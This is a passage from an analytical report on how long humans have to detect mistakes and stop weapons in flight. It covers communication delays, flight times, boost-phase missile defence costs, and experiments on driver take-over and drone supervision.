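An underwater vehicle can also surface and use ordinary radio. Underwater gliders, which travel by changing their buoyancy, surface from time to time to send data by satellite and collect new instructions. Most of the delay is then the wait for the vehicle to surface. If it surfaces every six hours, a command waits three hours on average, then arrives in well under a second once the antenna is above water. A glider also cannot surface quickly, because it moves at no more than about 0.5 metres per second. Submarines can raise a mast, release a buoy or tow an antenna at shallow depth, but Furgolle considers none of these particularly suitable for small vehicles.

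Every transmission also risks revealing the sender. An enemy can hear an acoustic modem, and radar or a lookout can spot a mast. Listening is much safer, so a hidden vehicle may be able to receive a stop command even when its commanders avoid asking it to send evidence. A supervisor who transmits by sound also risks being detected.

Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, studied how a future American attack submarine could operate several uncrewed vehicles. They conclude that the continuous control used for aerial drones will not transfer to the sea. Crews would control a vehicle while it is near the submarine and receive only occasional status updates when it is farther away. They also assume that using weapons will still require continuous human supervision. If so, the figures above imply that such attacks are possible only at short distances, unless the vehicle trails a cable.

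Navies also have a practical reason to supervise less closely. In Landreth and Pfau's model, four crews with eight vehicles can scan 240 miles a day if each crew handles one vehicle at a time, and 659 miles if each can handle three. Landreth and Pfau call the ratio of three a first approximation, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Satellites and remotely piloted aircraft

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at an altitude of about 35,800 km. A command takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, or 0.28 seconds if the satellite is near the horizon at both ends. A picture and the command sent in response therefore spend about half a second in transit. Better equipment cannot shorten this delay, because radio already travels at the speed of light.

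In practice, the delay is longer because the aircraft has to compress its video, which ground networks then carry onward, sometimes to another continent. For American Predator and Reaper drones flown by satellite, accounts usually give a delay of one to two seconds between moving the controls and seeing the result. The US Air Force long used a second crew near the runway, with a direct radio link, for take-off and landing. Two seconds matter a great deal to a crew with only seconds to decide, like the F-15E crew over Kosovo, but little to one watching a building for hours.

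Satellites in low orbit are much closer. Xu, Lou and Alouini give altitudes of 400 to 2,000 km, so a signal reaches a satellite directly overhead in 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds. But each satellite circles the Earth every 90 to 120 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time. The gap between a single station's contacts with the same satellite is therefore at least 80 minutes. Even if the satellite passed over the station on every 90-minute orbit and stayed in view for 10 minutes, a command issued at a random moment would wait 36 minutes on average. The real average is longer because the Earth turns beneath the orbit, so some passes miss the station.

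More ground stations shorten the gaps, and relays between satellites can close them. The operator sends the command to any satellite in view, and satellites relay it by radio or laser to the intended one. A route of 10,000 km adds 33 milliseconds, and a relay through geostationary orbit adds about a quarter of a second. A drone or ship that communicates through a large constellation can use any satellite overhead and switch to the next as the first one sets.

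### The horizon

Radio from the ground seldom suffers a noticeable delay, but the curve of the Earth can block it. Allowing for the slight bending of radio waves in the air, the greatest distance between two antennas over flat ground or open sea is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. In the reference engagement on land, the drone searches 15 km from its crew. If the crew's antenna stands 2 metres high and the drone flies at 100 metres, they could keep contact up to 47 km. But once the drone dives below 5 metres, the ground blocks the signal even on a perfect plain. Buildings, trees and hills block it earlier. If they cut the link at 50 metres and the drone descends at 40 metres per second, the crew loses both picture and control for the last 1.25 seconds.

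The same limit applies to the sea-skimming missile throughout its flight. Flying at a height of 5 metres, it is out of range of a ship's antenna mounted at 20 metres after 28 km. An aircraft relaying the signal from 1,000 metres would extend this to about 139 km. The limit does not affect the fighter's missile, since two antennas at an altitude of 10 km can communicate when more than 800 km apart. A signal travels the 60 km to this missile in 0.2 milliseconds, so whether the crew can stop it depends on whether it has a receiver and whether the enemy is jamming the signal.

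On a small drone, the camera, video compression and screen cause nearly all the delay. If together they take 100 milliseconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second is 3 metres ahead of where the picture shows it. This makes steering harder but takes up little of the time available to call off an attack.

### Jamming and fibre-optic control

A jammer lowers S/N in the data-rate formula by adding noise at the receiver, and its effect depends on where it is. Suppose the drone is 15 km from its crew and 1 km from a jammer that protects the target, and the crew and the jammer transmit with equal power. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so at the drone the jammer's signal is 225 times as strong as the crew's. If a hill hides the jammer from the crew, their receiver picks up little of the noise, so they may see a clear picture of the wrong target but be unable to call the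 drone off.

A stop command is easier to send through jamming than video because it is short. In a band 2 MHz wide, an S/N of 1/225 still permits about 13 kbit/s in theory, which is too slow for video but enough to send a 200-bit command in about 16 milliseconds. Ordinary radios fall well short of this theoretical limit, and a stronger or closer jammer lowers it. Giving the stop command its own slow, heavily protected channel improves its chances of getting through, as do directional antennas and changes of frequency.

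In the war in Ukraine, both sides have flown drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them. Light covers 15 km of fibre in 0.075 milliseconds, and neither jammers nor the horizon affect the signal. The crew can usually watch and steer until impact, including the last seconds near the ground, when a radio-controlled drone loses its link. But the spool adds weight, the fibre's length limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break.

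### Computer networks

A message through 10,000 km of fibre takes 50 milliseconds, plus a little for the equipment along the way. For malware, waiting for contact adds far more delay than the distance does. Firewalls commonly block connections from outside, so malware often has to "call home" by contacting a server its operators control to fetch instructions. If it does so every hour, a stop command takes 30 minutes on average to reach it. If it never calls home, or lands on a machine without an internet connection, its operators have no recall link.

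The wait does more harm if the malware spreads. If every copy infects one new machine per minute, a single infection becomes 1,024 within ten minutes. Malware that contacts its operators every ten minutes could infect about a thousand machines before the first copy receives the order to stop. New copies may also reach networks from which they cannot contact the operators.

The victims' defences can make this worse. Defenders often block the server that malware contacts, because it may be sending harmful instructions. If the attackers have realised that they hit the wrong network, the block also stops their command to halt the malware. The attackers can then no longer intervene, but the defenders still can, by disconnecting their machines.

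### Stop commands and evidence

McFarland's two requirements, enough information and enough ability to affect the weapon, place very different demands on a link. The table applies the formula to both messages, assuming contact already exists.

| Link | Data rate | Picture to the crew | Stop command to the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 10 km | 10 kbit/s | 107 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| VLF radio to a submarine | 200 bit/s | No return channel | About 1 second |
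| Underwater light, 50 metres | 10 Mbit/s | 0.1 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Drone radio, 15 km | 5 Mbit/s (assumed) | 0.2 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Geostationary satellite | 5 Mbit/s (assumed) | 0.44 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Internet cable, 10,000 km | 100 Mbit/s (assumed) | 0.06 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Under water, a crew can have a working stop command but not the sensor data that would show them a reason to use it. A single image may not be enough, since the F-15E's officer had to watch the picture become clearer. If the evidence comes from elsewhere, as when headquarters learns by telephone that a ship is neutral or that a ceasefire has begun, only the command has to reach the weapon, and a slow one-way link may be enough. But over such a link, the crew won't learn of a mistake that only the weapon's sensors could show.

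A vehicle with a slow link can send a description instead of a picture. Khalil and colleagues survey methods in which software on the vehicle extracts the information relevant to the task, such as an object's type and location and a confidence score. At 10 kbit/s, a 1,000-bit description takes only 0.1 seconds to send and reaches a receiver 10 km away after a total of 6.8 seconds. Some systems then generate an image from the description at the receiving end.

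This method has a serious weakness for a supervisor looking for errors. If the vehicle's software mistakes a ferry for a warship, it will send the word "warship", and the generated image will show a convincing warship. Khalil and colleagues warn that reconstructions can contain plausible but false details and advise against treating them as exact evidence. A compromise would be to send the description first, then a small part of the original picture around the target. Sending a tenth of the picture would take 10 seconds, compared with 100 for the whole picture.

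### When the link fails

A weapon that loses contact follows the rule its designers or crew gave it in advance. It may continue the attack, return, wait at a safe place, or abort, for example by shutting down or destroying itself. Many civilian drones fly back to their starting point. A missile usually can't return, so its designers must choose between continuing and aborting. Some vehicles try to restore the link. Cosimo and colleagues describe an earlier trial in Norwegian waters in which underwater vehicles detected that they had lost contact and moved until they regained it.

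If a weapon continues by default when it receives no signal, a jammer that blocks the stop command takes away the crew's window to intervene. If it aborts by default, the enemy can defeat it just by jamming it, which gives armed forces a strong reason to prefer weapons that continue. But aborting on silence also gives the crew a way to stop the weapon that jamming cannot block, because they only have to stop transmitting.

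Such a weapon needs a limit on how long it will continue without a message from its crew. Suppose the crew sends a "continue" message every 10 seconds and the weapon aborts after missing three in a row, about 30 seconds. If one message in ten is lost at random, the weapon will abort by mistake in about 8 percent of 1,000-second missions. Waiting for a fourth missed message cuts this to about 1 percent but delays a deliberate stop by 10 seconds. Terrain or jamming can block many messages in succession, which would make mistaken aborts more common than this calculation suggests.

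The rule for lost contact can also change during an attack. A drone might return if it loses contact while searching but continue if it loses contact in its final dive, when the ground would probably have blocked the signal anyway. Under water, long silences are normal, so aborting after 30 seconds without contact would end almost every mission. A fixed expiry time works better because the vehicle needs only a clock. Malware can also carry an expiry date, but it relies on the infected computer's clock, which may be wrong.

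## Calculated flight times and the last moment to stop a weapon

After launch, a weapon's flight limits how long anyone has to stop it. The basic calculation is simple:

time-to-effect = distance / average speed

Armed forces seldom publish exact speeds, so the calculations below use round figures typical of each class of weapon. Real missiles also speed up while their motors burn and slow down afterwards, so the results are approximate.

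### The five moving weapons

Five of the seven reference engagements involve a weapon that travels to its target. Where an engagement does not specify the distance, the table uses an assumed one.

| Weapon | Distance | Average speed | Time-to-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo against a ship | 20 km | 50 knots (25.7 m/s) | 13 minutes |
| Sea-skimming missile against a ship | 100 km (assumed) | 300 m/s | 5.6 minutes |
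| Faster sea-skimming missile | 100 km (assumed) | 900 m/s | 1.9 minutes |
| Loitering drone, once it has chosen a target | 1 km (assumed), then a dive from 100 metres | 30 m/s, then 40 m/s | 36 seconds |
| Air-to-air missile | 60 km | 900 m/s | 67 seconds |
| Interceptor against a satellite | 500 km up (assumed) | 2.5 km/s | 200 seconds |

The target's movement also changes the flight time. If the ship sails towards the torpedo at 20 knots, they meet after 9 minutes. If it sails away at that speed, the torpedo needs almost 22 minutes and has to run 33 km, which may be farther than its fuel allows. An aircraft flying towards the air-to-air missile at 250 m/s shortens the missile's flight to 52 seconds, and one flying away at that speed lengthens it to 92 seconds.

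The drone takes more than eight minutes to fly the 15 km from its crew, and it may then search for an hour. But if the drone selects its own target, the crew can't object to that target until the drone has selected it, when only 36 seconds remain.

The time available may be much shorter than these figures. If the fighter's crew learns only after 40 seconds that the aircraft ahead is friendly, 27 seconds of the missile's flight are left.

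### How much warning the target gets

The horizon that limits a ship's radio also limits its radar, so an antenna at 20 metres cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until the missile is about 28 km away. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s in about 30. Raising the antenna to 40 metres adds only about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 8 against the faster one. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres could detect such a missile from 235 km away, so the radar would cover an entire 100 km flight.

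The radar and the interceptor use up part of this time. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm the object is real and work out its course, and the ship wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km away with an interceptor that flies at 900 m/s. The slower missile reaches the 5 km mark 77 seconds after it appears, and the interceptor needs about 6 seconds to get there. That leaves the crew 61 seconds to decide, compared with 10 seconds against the faster missile. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to a sixth because the radar and the interceptor take as long as before.

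The horizon limits the attacker too. In a 100 km attack at 300 m/s, a launching ship with the same antenna height and no relay aircraft can contact its missile for the first 93 seconds, and the target can see it for the last 93. For almost two and a half minutes in between, neither ship can intervene.

A slow weapon can give less warning than a fast one. A cruise missile flying at 240 m/s takes 69 minutes to cover 1,000 km. If it flies 50 metres above flat ground, a radar with a 20-metre antenna detects it 48 km away, about three minutes before it arrives. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needs about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Satellites can detect its hot exhaust within about 45 seconds of launch, so the country under attack could have about 39 minutes of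 warning, minus the time its officers need to confirm the alarm.

### Faster and slower weapons

Other weapons extend the scale at both ends.

| Weapon | Example | Time-to-effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 100 metres at 300 m/s | 0.3 seconds |
| High-powered laser against an ICBM | Beam held on the missile | 5 to 20 seconds |
| Artillery shell | 20 km at 330 m/s | 1 minute |
| ICBM | 11,000 km | 40 minutes |
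| Cruise missile | 1,000 km at 240 m/s | 69 minutes |
| Co-orbital anti-satellite weapon | Waits in orbit, then approaches | Hours to years |

Some armoured vehicles carry an active protection system, which detects an incoming grenade by radar and destroys it just before it hits. A person cannot approve the shot in a third of a second, so the crew can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on, for example when their own infantry are walking beside the vehicle.

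A laser beam crosses 600 km in two milliseconds, but it needs time to heat its target. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that a 3-megawatt laser would have to stay focused on an ICBM for 5 to 20 seconds to disable it. Current lasers are far from this performance and need some seconds to disable even a drone. An operator who notices a mistake during those seconds can switch the beam off, so the time to intervene is longer than the beam's travel time.

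A laser's operator has more difficulty judging when to stop if the target is a satellite. According to CSIS's *Counterspace Weapons 101* (2019), a laser can dazzle a satellite's optics temporarily or blind them permanently, and only the satellite's owner knows which has happened. The attacker could therefore cause permanent damage without realising it.

A co-orbital weapon is a satellite that attacks another satellite. Its owner puts it into orbit and later manoeuvres it close to the target, where it may explode or grab the target with a robotic arm. The owner can call off the approach during any contact with a ground station. If there is only one contact per orbit, the last chance to call it off may come up to 90 minutes before the attack.

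### The point of no return

An ICBM flies for 40 minutes, but the country that launched it cannot stop it after launch. Armed forces fit test missiles with devices that destroy them on command if they stray, but leave these devices out of missiles on alert, partly because an enemy who obtained the code could disable the whole force. By contrast, the crew of a loitering drone with a working link has half a minute to intervene.

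When a recall link exists, the point of no return depends on how sharply the weapon can turn. To pass a target at a distance d while accelerating sideways at a rate a, a missile needs roughly

t = √(2d/a)

A sea-skimming missile that can turn at 5 g (49 m/s²) and has to clear the ship by 100 metres must start turning 2 seconds before impact. An air-to-air missile that turns at 20 g needs 1 second to clear the same distance. An interceptor has to miss a satellite by only about 10 metres, so accelerating at 1 g is enough if it starts 1.4 seconds before the collision. A torpedo with a turning radius of 150 metres has to start turning about 6 seconds before impact.

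The drone is the exception because its last phase is so short. Diving at 40 m/s and pulling out at 3 g, it needs 54 metres of height to level off. If it dives from 100 metres, the crew has little more than a second after the dive begins to make it pull out.

For most weapons, the link therefore makes the difference between having almost the whole flight to intervene and having none of it.

| Weapon | Can the user stop it in flight? | User's point of no return |
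|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | No | Launch |
| Ordinary artillery shell | No | Firing |
| Wire-guided torpedo | Yes, while the wire holds | The wire breaks, or about 6 seconds before impact |
| Torpedo without a wire | Usually not | Launch |
| Sea-skimming missile | Some types | Launch, loss of contact, or about 2 seconds before impact |
| Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile | Yes, by redirecting it | The last message that leaves it room to turn away |
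| Loitering munition | Some types | Launch for the Harpy; about 1 second into the final dive for the drone above |
| Air-to-air missile | Some types | Launch, or about 1 second before impact |
| Anti-satellite interceptor | Depends on the design | Launch, or 1 to 2 seconds before the collision |

Designers sometimes give operators a way to stop a weapon without intending to. Some air-to-air missiles home in on reflections of the fighter's own radar beam. The pilot has to keep the beam on the target until impact, which is dangerous in combat, but can usually make the missile miss by turning the beam away. Newer missiles carry their own radar for the last part of the flight, so the fighter can turn back sooner, but its crew may no longer be able to intervene.

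A guidance wire can also fail early. If it breaks five minutes after launch, when the torpedo has covered 7.7 km, the crew can no longer intervene during the remaining eight minutes, and the torpedo may go on searching for a target by itself.

### Redirecting a cruise missile

On a long flight, a recall link can give operators a long time to intervene, as the American Tomahawk cruise missile shows. The US Navy at first used it as a fire-and-forget weapon. In 1995, *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management* (LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues) described plans for a two-way link through which missiles would report their condition during flight and an operator could divert them to other targets. The resulting version, the Tactical Tomahawk, entered service in September 2004. It accepts several kinds of message that change its mission in flight, including an order to attack a new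 target (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018, *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet*).

Suppose a Tomahawk has 1,000 km to fly at 240 m/s, and headquarters learns after 40 minutes that the target is a hospital. The missile has covered 576 km and has 29 minutes left. If officers take 10 minutes to confirm the report and another 5 to approve and send the order, they have 14 minutes to spare. They also need somewhere to send the missile, such as another target or an empty area within its remaining range.

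The planners mainly wanted to avoid wasting missiles. If one failed, the operator could divert another to its target, and if the first missiles had already destroyed a target, the operator could send the rest elsewhere. LoPresto and colleagues' prototype display reflected this purpose. It showed a strike in green and blue while it went to plan, and the operator had to act only when a yellow or red warning appeared. The display would not have warned the operator about a missile that was on course for a wrongly chosen building.

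### Decision time in boost-phase missile defence

Physicists have calculated in unusual detail how long a defending country would have to decide whether to fire an interceptor at an ICBM while the missile's engines are still burning. The time is short, and a mistake could mean firing at a rocket carrying a civilian satellite.

The American Physical Society divides an ICBM's flight into three phases. The boost phase lasts three to five minutes, until the engines stop. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. It then re-enters the atmosphere in the terminal phase, which lasts less than a minute. The interceptors that now protect the continental United States work in midcourse, where officers have many minutes to decide. But by then the missile may have released decoys that are hard to tell from the warhead. An early shot is attractive because during boost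 the missile is a single object with a bright exhaust plume.

The interceptor needs a firing solution, a calculated course that would bring it to the missile. Its flying time is what remains after several deductions:

interceptor's flying time = latest useful intercept − time of firing solution − decision time

The society applied this to models of two North Korean missiles. The times count from the ICBM's launch.

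| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Firing solution available | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Latest intercept to protect the whole continental United States | 260 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Engines burn out | 289 seconds | About 170 seconds |
| Left for decision and interceptor's flight | 195 seconds | 100 seconds |

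Detection takes so long partly because of clouds. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, trace the figures to a 2003 study by the society, which assumed that satellites would not see a missile until it had climbed to 7 km. A solid-fuel missile climbs faster, so satellites see it sooner, but it also finishes burning much sooner. The interceptor has to hit the missile before burnout because a missile near full speed can already send its warhead as far as some American cities.

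The interceptor has little time to cover the distance to the point of intercept. Its launcher typically has to stay 500 km or more away, because the United States cannot expect to station interceptors in China or Russia. An interceptor that accelerates evenly to 5 km/s over 50 seconds covers about 850 km in 195 seconds. In 100 seconds it covers about 375 km, which is less than the required 500 km even if the decision takes no time.

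The society's more detailed model gives a similar result. In it, an interceptor with a speed of 5 km/s could not reach a Hwasong-18 launched from north-central North Korea towards Boston in time from any safe position. Against a Hwasong-15 on the same course, the interceptor could succeed from a strip of sea off North Korea's east coast if North Korean air defences reached no more than 100 km offshore and the interceptor was launched as soon as it had a firing solution. If the air defences reached 200 km, only a very small area would remain.

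The society defines "decision time" as any further delay while people check whether the object is an ICBM, another kind of rocket or a decoy, and whether their own system is working properly. Allowing 30 seconds for this would cut the interceptor's reach by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18. A Hwasong-15 aimed at Los Angeles is easier to intercept, so the defenders could take some time to decide. But North Korea chooses the course, and the defenders have to fire before they know which city is the target.

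These conclusions have changed little in two decades. *BPI Executive Summary and Findings*, which summarises the society's 2003 study, concluded that defending against liquid-fuel missiles might be technically feasible with interceptors much faster than those usually proposed, but that defending against solid-fuel missiles was unlikely to be practical. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later estimated that the time from detection to the end of boost is often as little as a minute and unlikely to exceed 250 seconds. In its 2025 report, the society accepts that better sensors and machine learning might produce a firing solution sooner, but notes that nobody has yet quantified how much time this would save.

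### The price of a longer decision

Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of where to put a launcher, because they pass over every country. President Trump ordered work on them in January 2025 as part of the missile defence programme now called Golden Dome. But an orbiting interceptor is near North Korea for only a small part of each orbit, so the system needs a great many to have one within reach at any moment. The society estimated how many it would need, with and without 30 seconds allowed for a decision.

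| Missiles launched together | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 interceptors | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Geometry explains most of the increase. An interceptor can cover a circle whose radius grows with its flying time, so the area grows with the square of that time. For these estimates, the society assumed that Alaska and the northernmost cities would not be defended, which allows an intercept of the Hwasong-15 as late as 285 seconds after launch. That leaves the interceptor 220 seconds of flying time if there is no pause for decision and 190 seconds if there is one. The pause therefore shrinks the circle's area by a factor of (220/190)², or 1.34, close to the society's increase of 38 percent for ten missiles.

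Against the Hwasong-18, the flying time falls from 120 seconds to 90, and the same rule gives a factor of 1.78. The society's numbers rise more, by a factor of 2.25, partly because its interceptors take about 40 seconds to reach full speed, which uses up a larger share of a shorter flight.

The society put the initial cost of the 5,500-interceptor system at $100 billion to $180 billion. The 30 seconds of decision time account for 1,500 of those interceptors, or about $27 billion to $49 billion, which is roughly $1 billion to $1.6 billion per second. The society acknowledges that cheaper launches could reduce these costs by a factor of ten or more. Against solid-fuel missiles, however, each second of decision time would require almost 700 additional interceptors.

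Stein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model. They combine detection, tracking, communication and decision into a single "release time" and try values of 45, 30 and 15 seconds. The 45-second value matches the society's figure for solid-fuel missiles, which includes no time for a decision. They consider it generous to the defender for slower missiles. A 15-second release would need a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated command system, and would leave "functionally no decision time". For a hypothetical missile that burns for only 100 seconds, the longer release times roughly double the number of interceptors required. With a 30-second release, stopping four such missiles would take more than 5,000 interceptors travelling at 4 km/s.

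An optimistic assumption about a missile can make the time available to stop it seem longer than it is. In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two supporters of orbiting interceptors, assumed they would have 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 before it released all its warheads. Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. By about 600 seconds, the missile would have released most of its ten warheads.

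### What is known about Golden Dome

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system like the one in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $448 billion without the orbiting interceptors (Defense One, 2026). The CBO's report does not state a release time, but Stein and colleagues infer from their own model that it used about 15 seconds. If they are right, the $1.2 trillion system would leave people practically no time to decide whether to fire.

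The Pentagon has not yet committed to producing the interceptors. Twelve companies are building prototypes under contracts worth $3.2 billion, and in August 2026 they completed the first of four rounds of tests, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, will decide on production only after the fourth round. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* gives 2029 as the date for a final test against a missile in flight. The Pentagon wants Golden Dome to have an initial capability by the summer of 2028, so the first version may lack proven orbiting interceptors.

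The command system is further along. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the system's first large tests checked software and the links from sensors to weapons. Guetlein's deputy said in November 2026 that the system had passed "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details of the tests are hard to obtain. Guetlein has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce", but Stein and colleagues could not tell from his statements whether it would shorten the release time. Even if it did, people would not necessarily have more time to intervene, because the Pentagon could instead use the saved seconds to reduce the number of interceptors it buys.

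An enemy can exploit a system that fires within seconds. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could use up the interceptors by regularly launching cheap research rockets whose exhaust looks like that of an ICBM. The system might also fire at a peaceful space launch. Even when it correctly fires at an ICBM, hitting the missile may not destroy the warhead, and the American Physical Society warns that a warhead falling short could explode in China, Russia or Canada.

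People could still intervene after firing the interceptor, if it accepts an order to turn away. The defenders could fire as soon as they have a firing solution and check the target during the interceptor's flight, which could last up to 220 seconds against a Hwasong-15. This would give them much more time than the 30 seconds in the society's calculations, without requiring a larger constellation for a single launch. But the interceptor cannot return to its orbit, so every false alarm would use one up. Other countries might also mistake the firing for an attack on their satellites, because such interceptors are, according to the society, potent anti-satellite weapons.

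Commanders could instead decide in advance to keep automatic firing switched off in peacetime, exclude other countries' announced space launches, and switch the system on in a crisis. A person would then have days to weigh the decision, but the system, while switched off, would not stop a missile launched without warning.

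## Experiments on how long people need

Speed and distance largely determine how long a weapon takes to arrive, but only experiments can show how long people need to catch a mistake. The richest data come from cars that drive themselves part of the time and then hand control back to the driver, whose role is similar to that of a weapons supervisor on the loop.

### Taking over from an automated car

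Researchers usually measure take-over time, which runs from a warning or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average take-over times in these studies, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

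Much of the range comes from differences in the task. In one experiment, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, people had a 60-second countdown before the car handed over control, and they took 19.8 seconds to resume control because they had no reason to hurry.

The table shows how much the average changed when experimenters varied one condition and kept the rest the same.

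| Condition | Change in take-over time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| A long deadline instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds | Six or more |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 seconds | Six or more |
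| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds | Five or fewer |
| A warning instead of none | −0.58 seconds | Six or more |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second | Six or more |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 seconds | Five or fewer |

People adjust their speed to the deadline, as the first row shows. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that drivers who had 3, 4, 6 or 7 seconds took an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively, or 38 to 51 percent of the time they had. Response times measured under a generous deadline therefore overestimate how long people need in a hurry, while those measured in an emergency leave out any thinking people skipped.

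Averages also don't show how long the slowest responses take. Across 397 conditions, the standard deviation of response times tended to rise with the average, with a correlation of 0.82. The standard deviation was 0.24 seconds in the stop-sign experiment and 9.3 seconds in the countdown experiment. If response times follow the same kind of distribution as in the formula for nuclear crews, one person in a hundred would need more than 1.6 seconds in the first experiment and 51 seconds in the second.

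These data also allow a rough check on the invented missile crew from the theory section. In the 14 driving studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12 percent higher than the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.48 in the nuclear formula. With that σ, a missile crew that has 45 seconds to think and needs a median of 25 would be too late in 11 percent of cases, between the 2.5 and 23 percent calculated earlier. Missile crews may well vary more than drivers, because their decisions are harder.

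Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the rest used simulators. Participants also knew that they were in an experiment and that the car would probably ask them to take over. They were one second faster on their second attempt, which suggests that surprise causes much of the delay, so people who have gone months without an alarm may be slower than the averages.

### Acting before understanding

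Take-over time is measured up to the driver's first response, even if that response is wrong. A later review of 51 studies found that shorter take-over times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies may explain part of this, since they make drivers respond faster and also cause crashes.

Both reviews found that warnings speed up responses and that longer deadlines slow them down, but their results differ on urgency and traffic. The 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues linked urgency to shorter take-over times, while the later review linked it to times 37 percent longer. Zhang and colleagues also found slower responses when other cars were nearby, whereas the later review found faster ones in heavy traffic. These differences make it risky to apply an average from either review to a particular situation on the road, and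 riskier still to apply it to a weapon.

Drivers also need situation awareness, which means knowing what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what is likely to happen next. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes that lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each scene, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road from memory and estimated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately with longer viewing, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

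Zhang and colleagues cite two other reviews with compatible conclusions about the whole task of taking over. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is enough.

The average driver therefore responds several seconds before they could describe the traffic around them well. Responding this early often works because slowing down is usually safe. A weapons crew often has no such safe option, so it depends more on understanding the situation, which takes longer.

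### One supervisor, several weapons

Military experiments have mostly tested how many weapons or vehicles one person can supervise. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that operators can redirect in flight. With 16 missiles, performance fell on three measures, and situation awareness fell too. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance starts to suffer when an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

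Queueing theory helps explain why such a threshold might exist. In the earlier example, cases waited an average of 80 seconds for a supervisor who was busy 80 percent of the time. If the supervisor were busy 70 percent of the time, the average wait would be 47 seconds, and at 90 percent it would be three minutes. A small increase in the number of missiles can therefore cause a large increase in delay.

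In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) studied where the delays come from. In their simulation, one operator supervised four armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operator had to keep them on schedule, steer them around threats and respond to changes in the plan. Each participant worked with one of four levels of computer support.

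| Level | What the computer did | Who fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a text table | The operator |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | Showed the timeline, predicted busy periods and recommended changes | The operator |
| Super active | Showed the timeline, then armed and fired the weapons automatically | The computer, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

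Engineers call the last arrangement management by exception. It puts the human on the loop, whereas the other three leave the decision to fire with the operator.

The 12 participants included nine officers or officer trainees, though none had flown a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour missions with 19 targets. The slower mission had seven unexpected events, such as a new target or a drone failure, and the faster one had 13, some less than a minute apart.

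Management by exception (the "super active" level) gave the best results on several measures, including the overall score and the total time drones spent waiting for attention. The active level did worst. At the slower tempo, the four levels did not differ in overall score by a statistically significant amount. At the faster tempo, super active scored significantly higher than active, but not than manual or passive. Only three people used each level, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences or exaggerated chance ones.

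The waiting times are more informative because the same pattern appeared at every level. Mitchell and colleagues divided them into time when the operator was working on the drone, time when the operator was busy with another drone, and time when the operator had not noticed that the drone needed anything. Failure to notice accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time on the slower mission and 72 percent on the faster one, while being busy with another drone accounted for only 5 and 11 percent. Operators who left drones waiting unnoticed tended to have low scores, with a correlation of −0.89.

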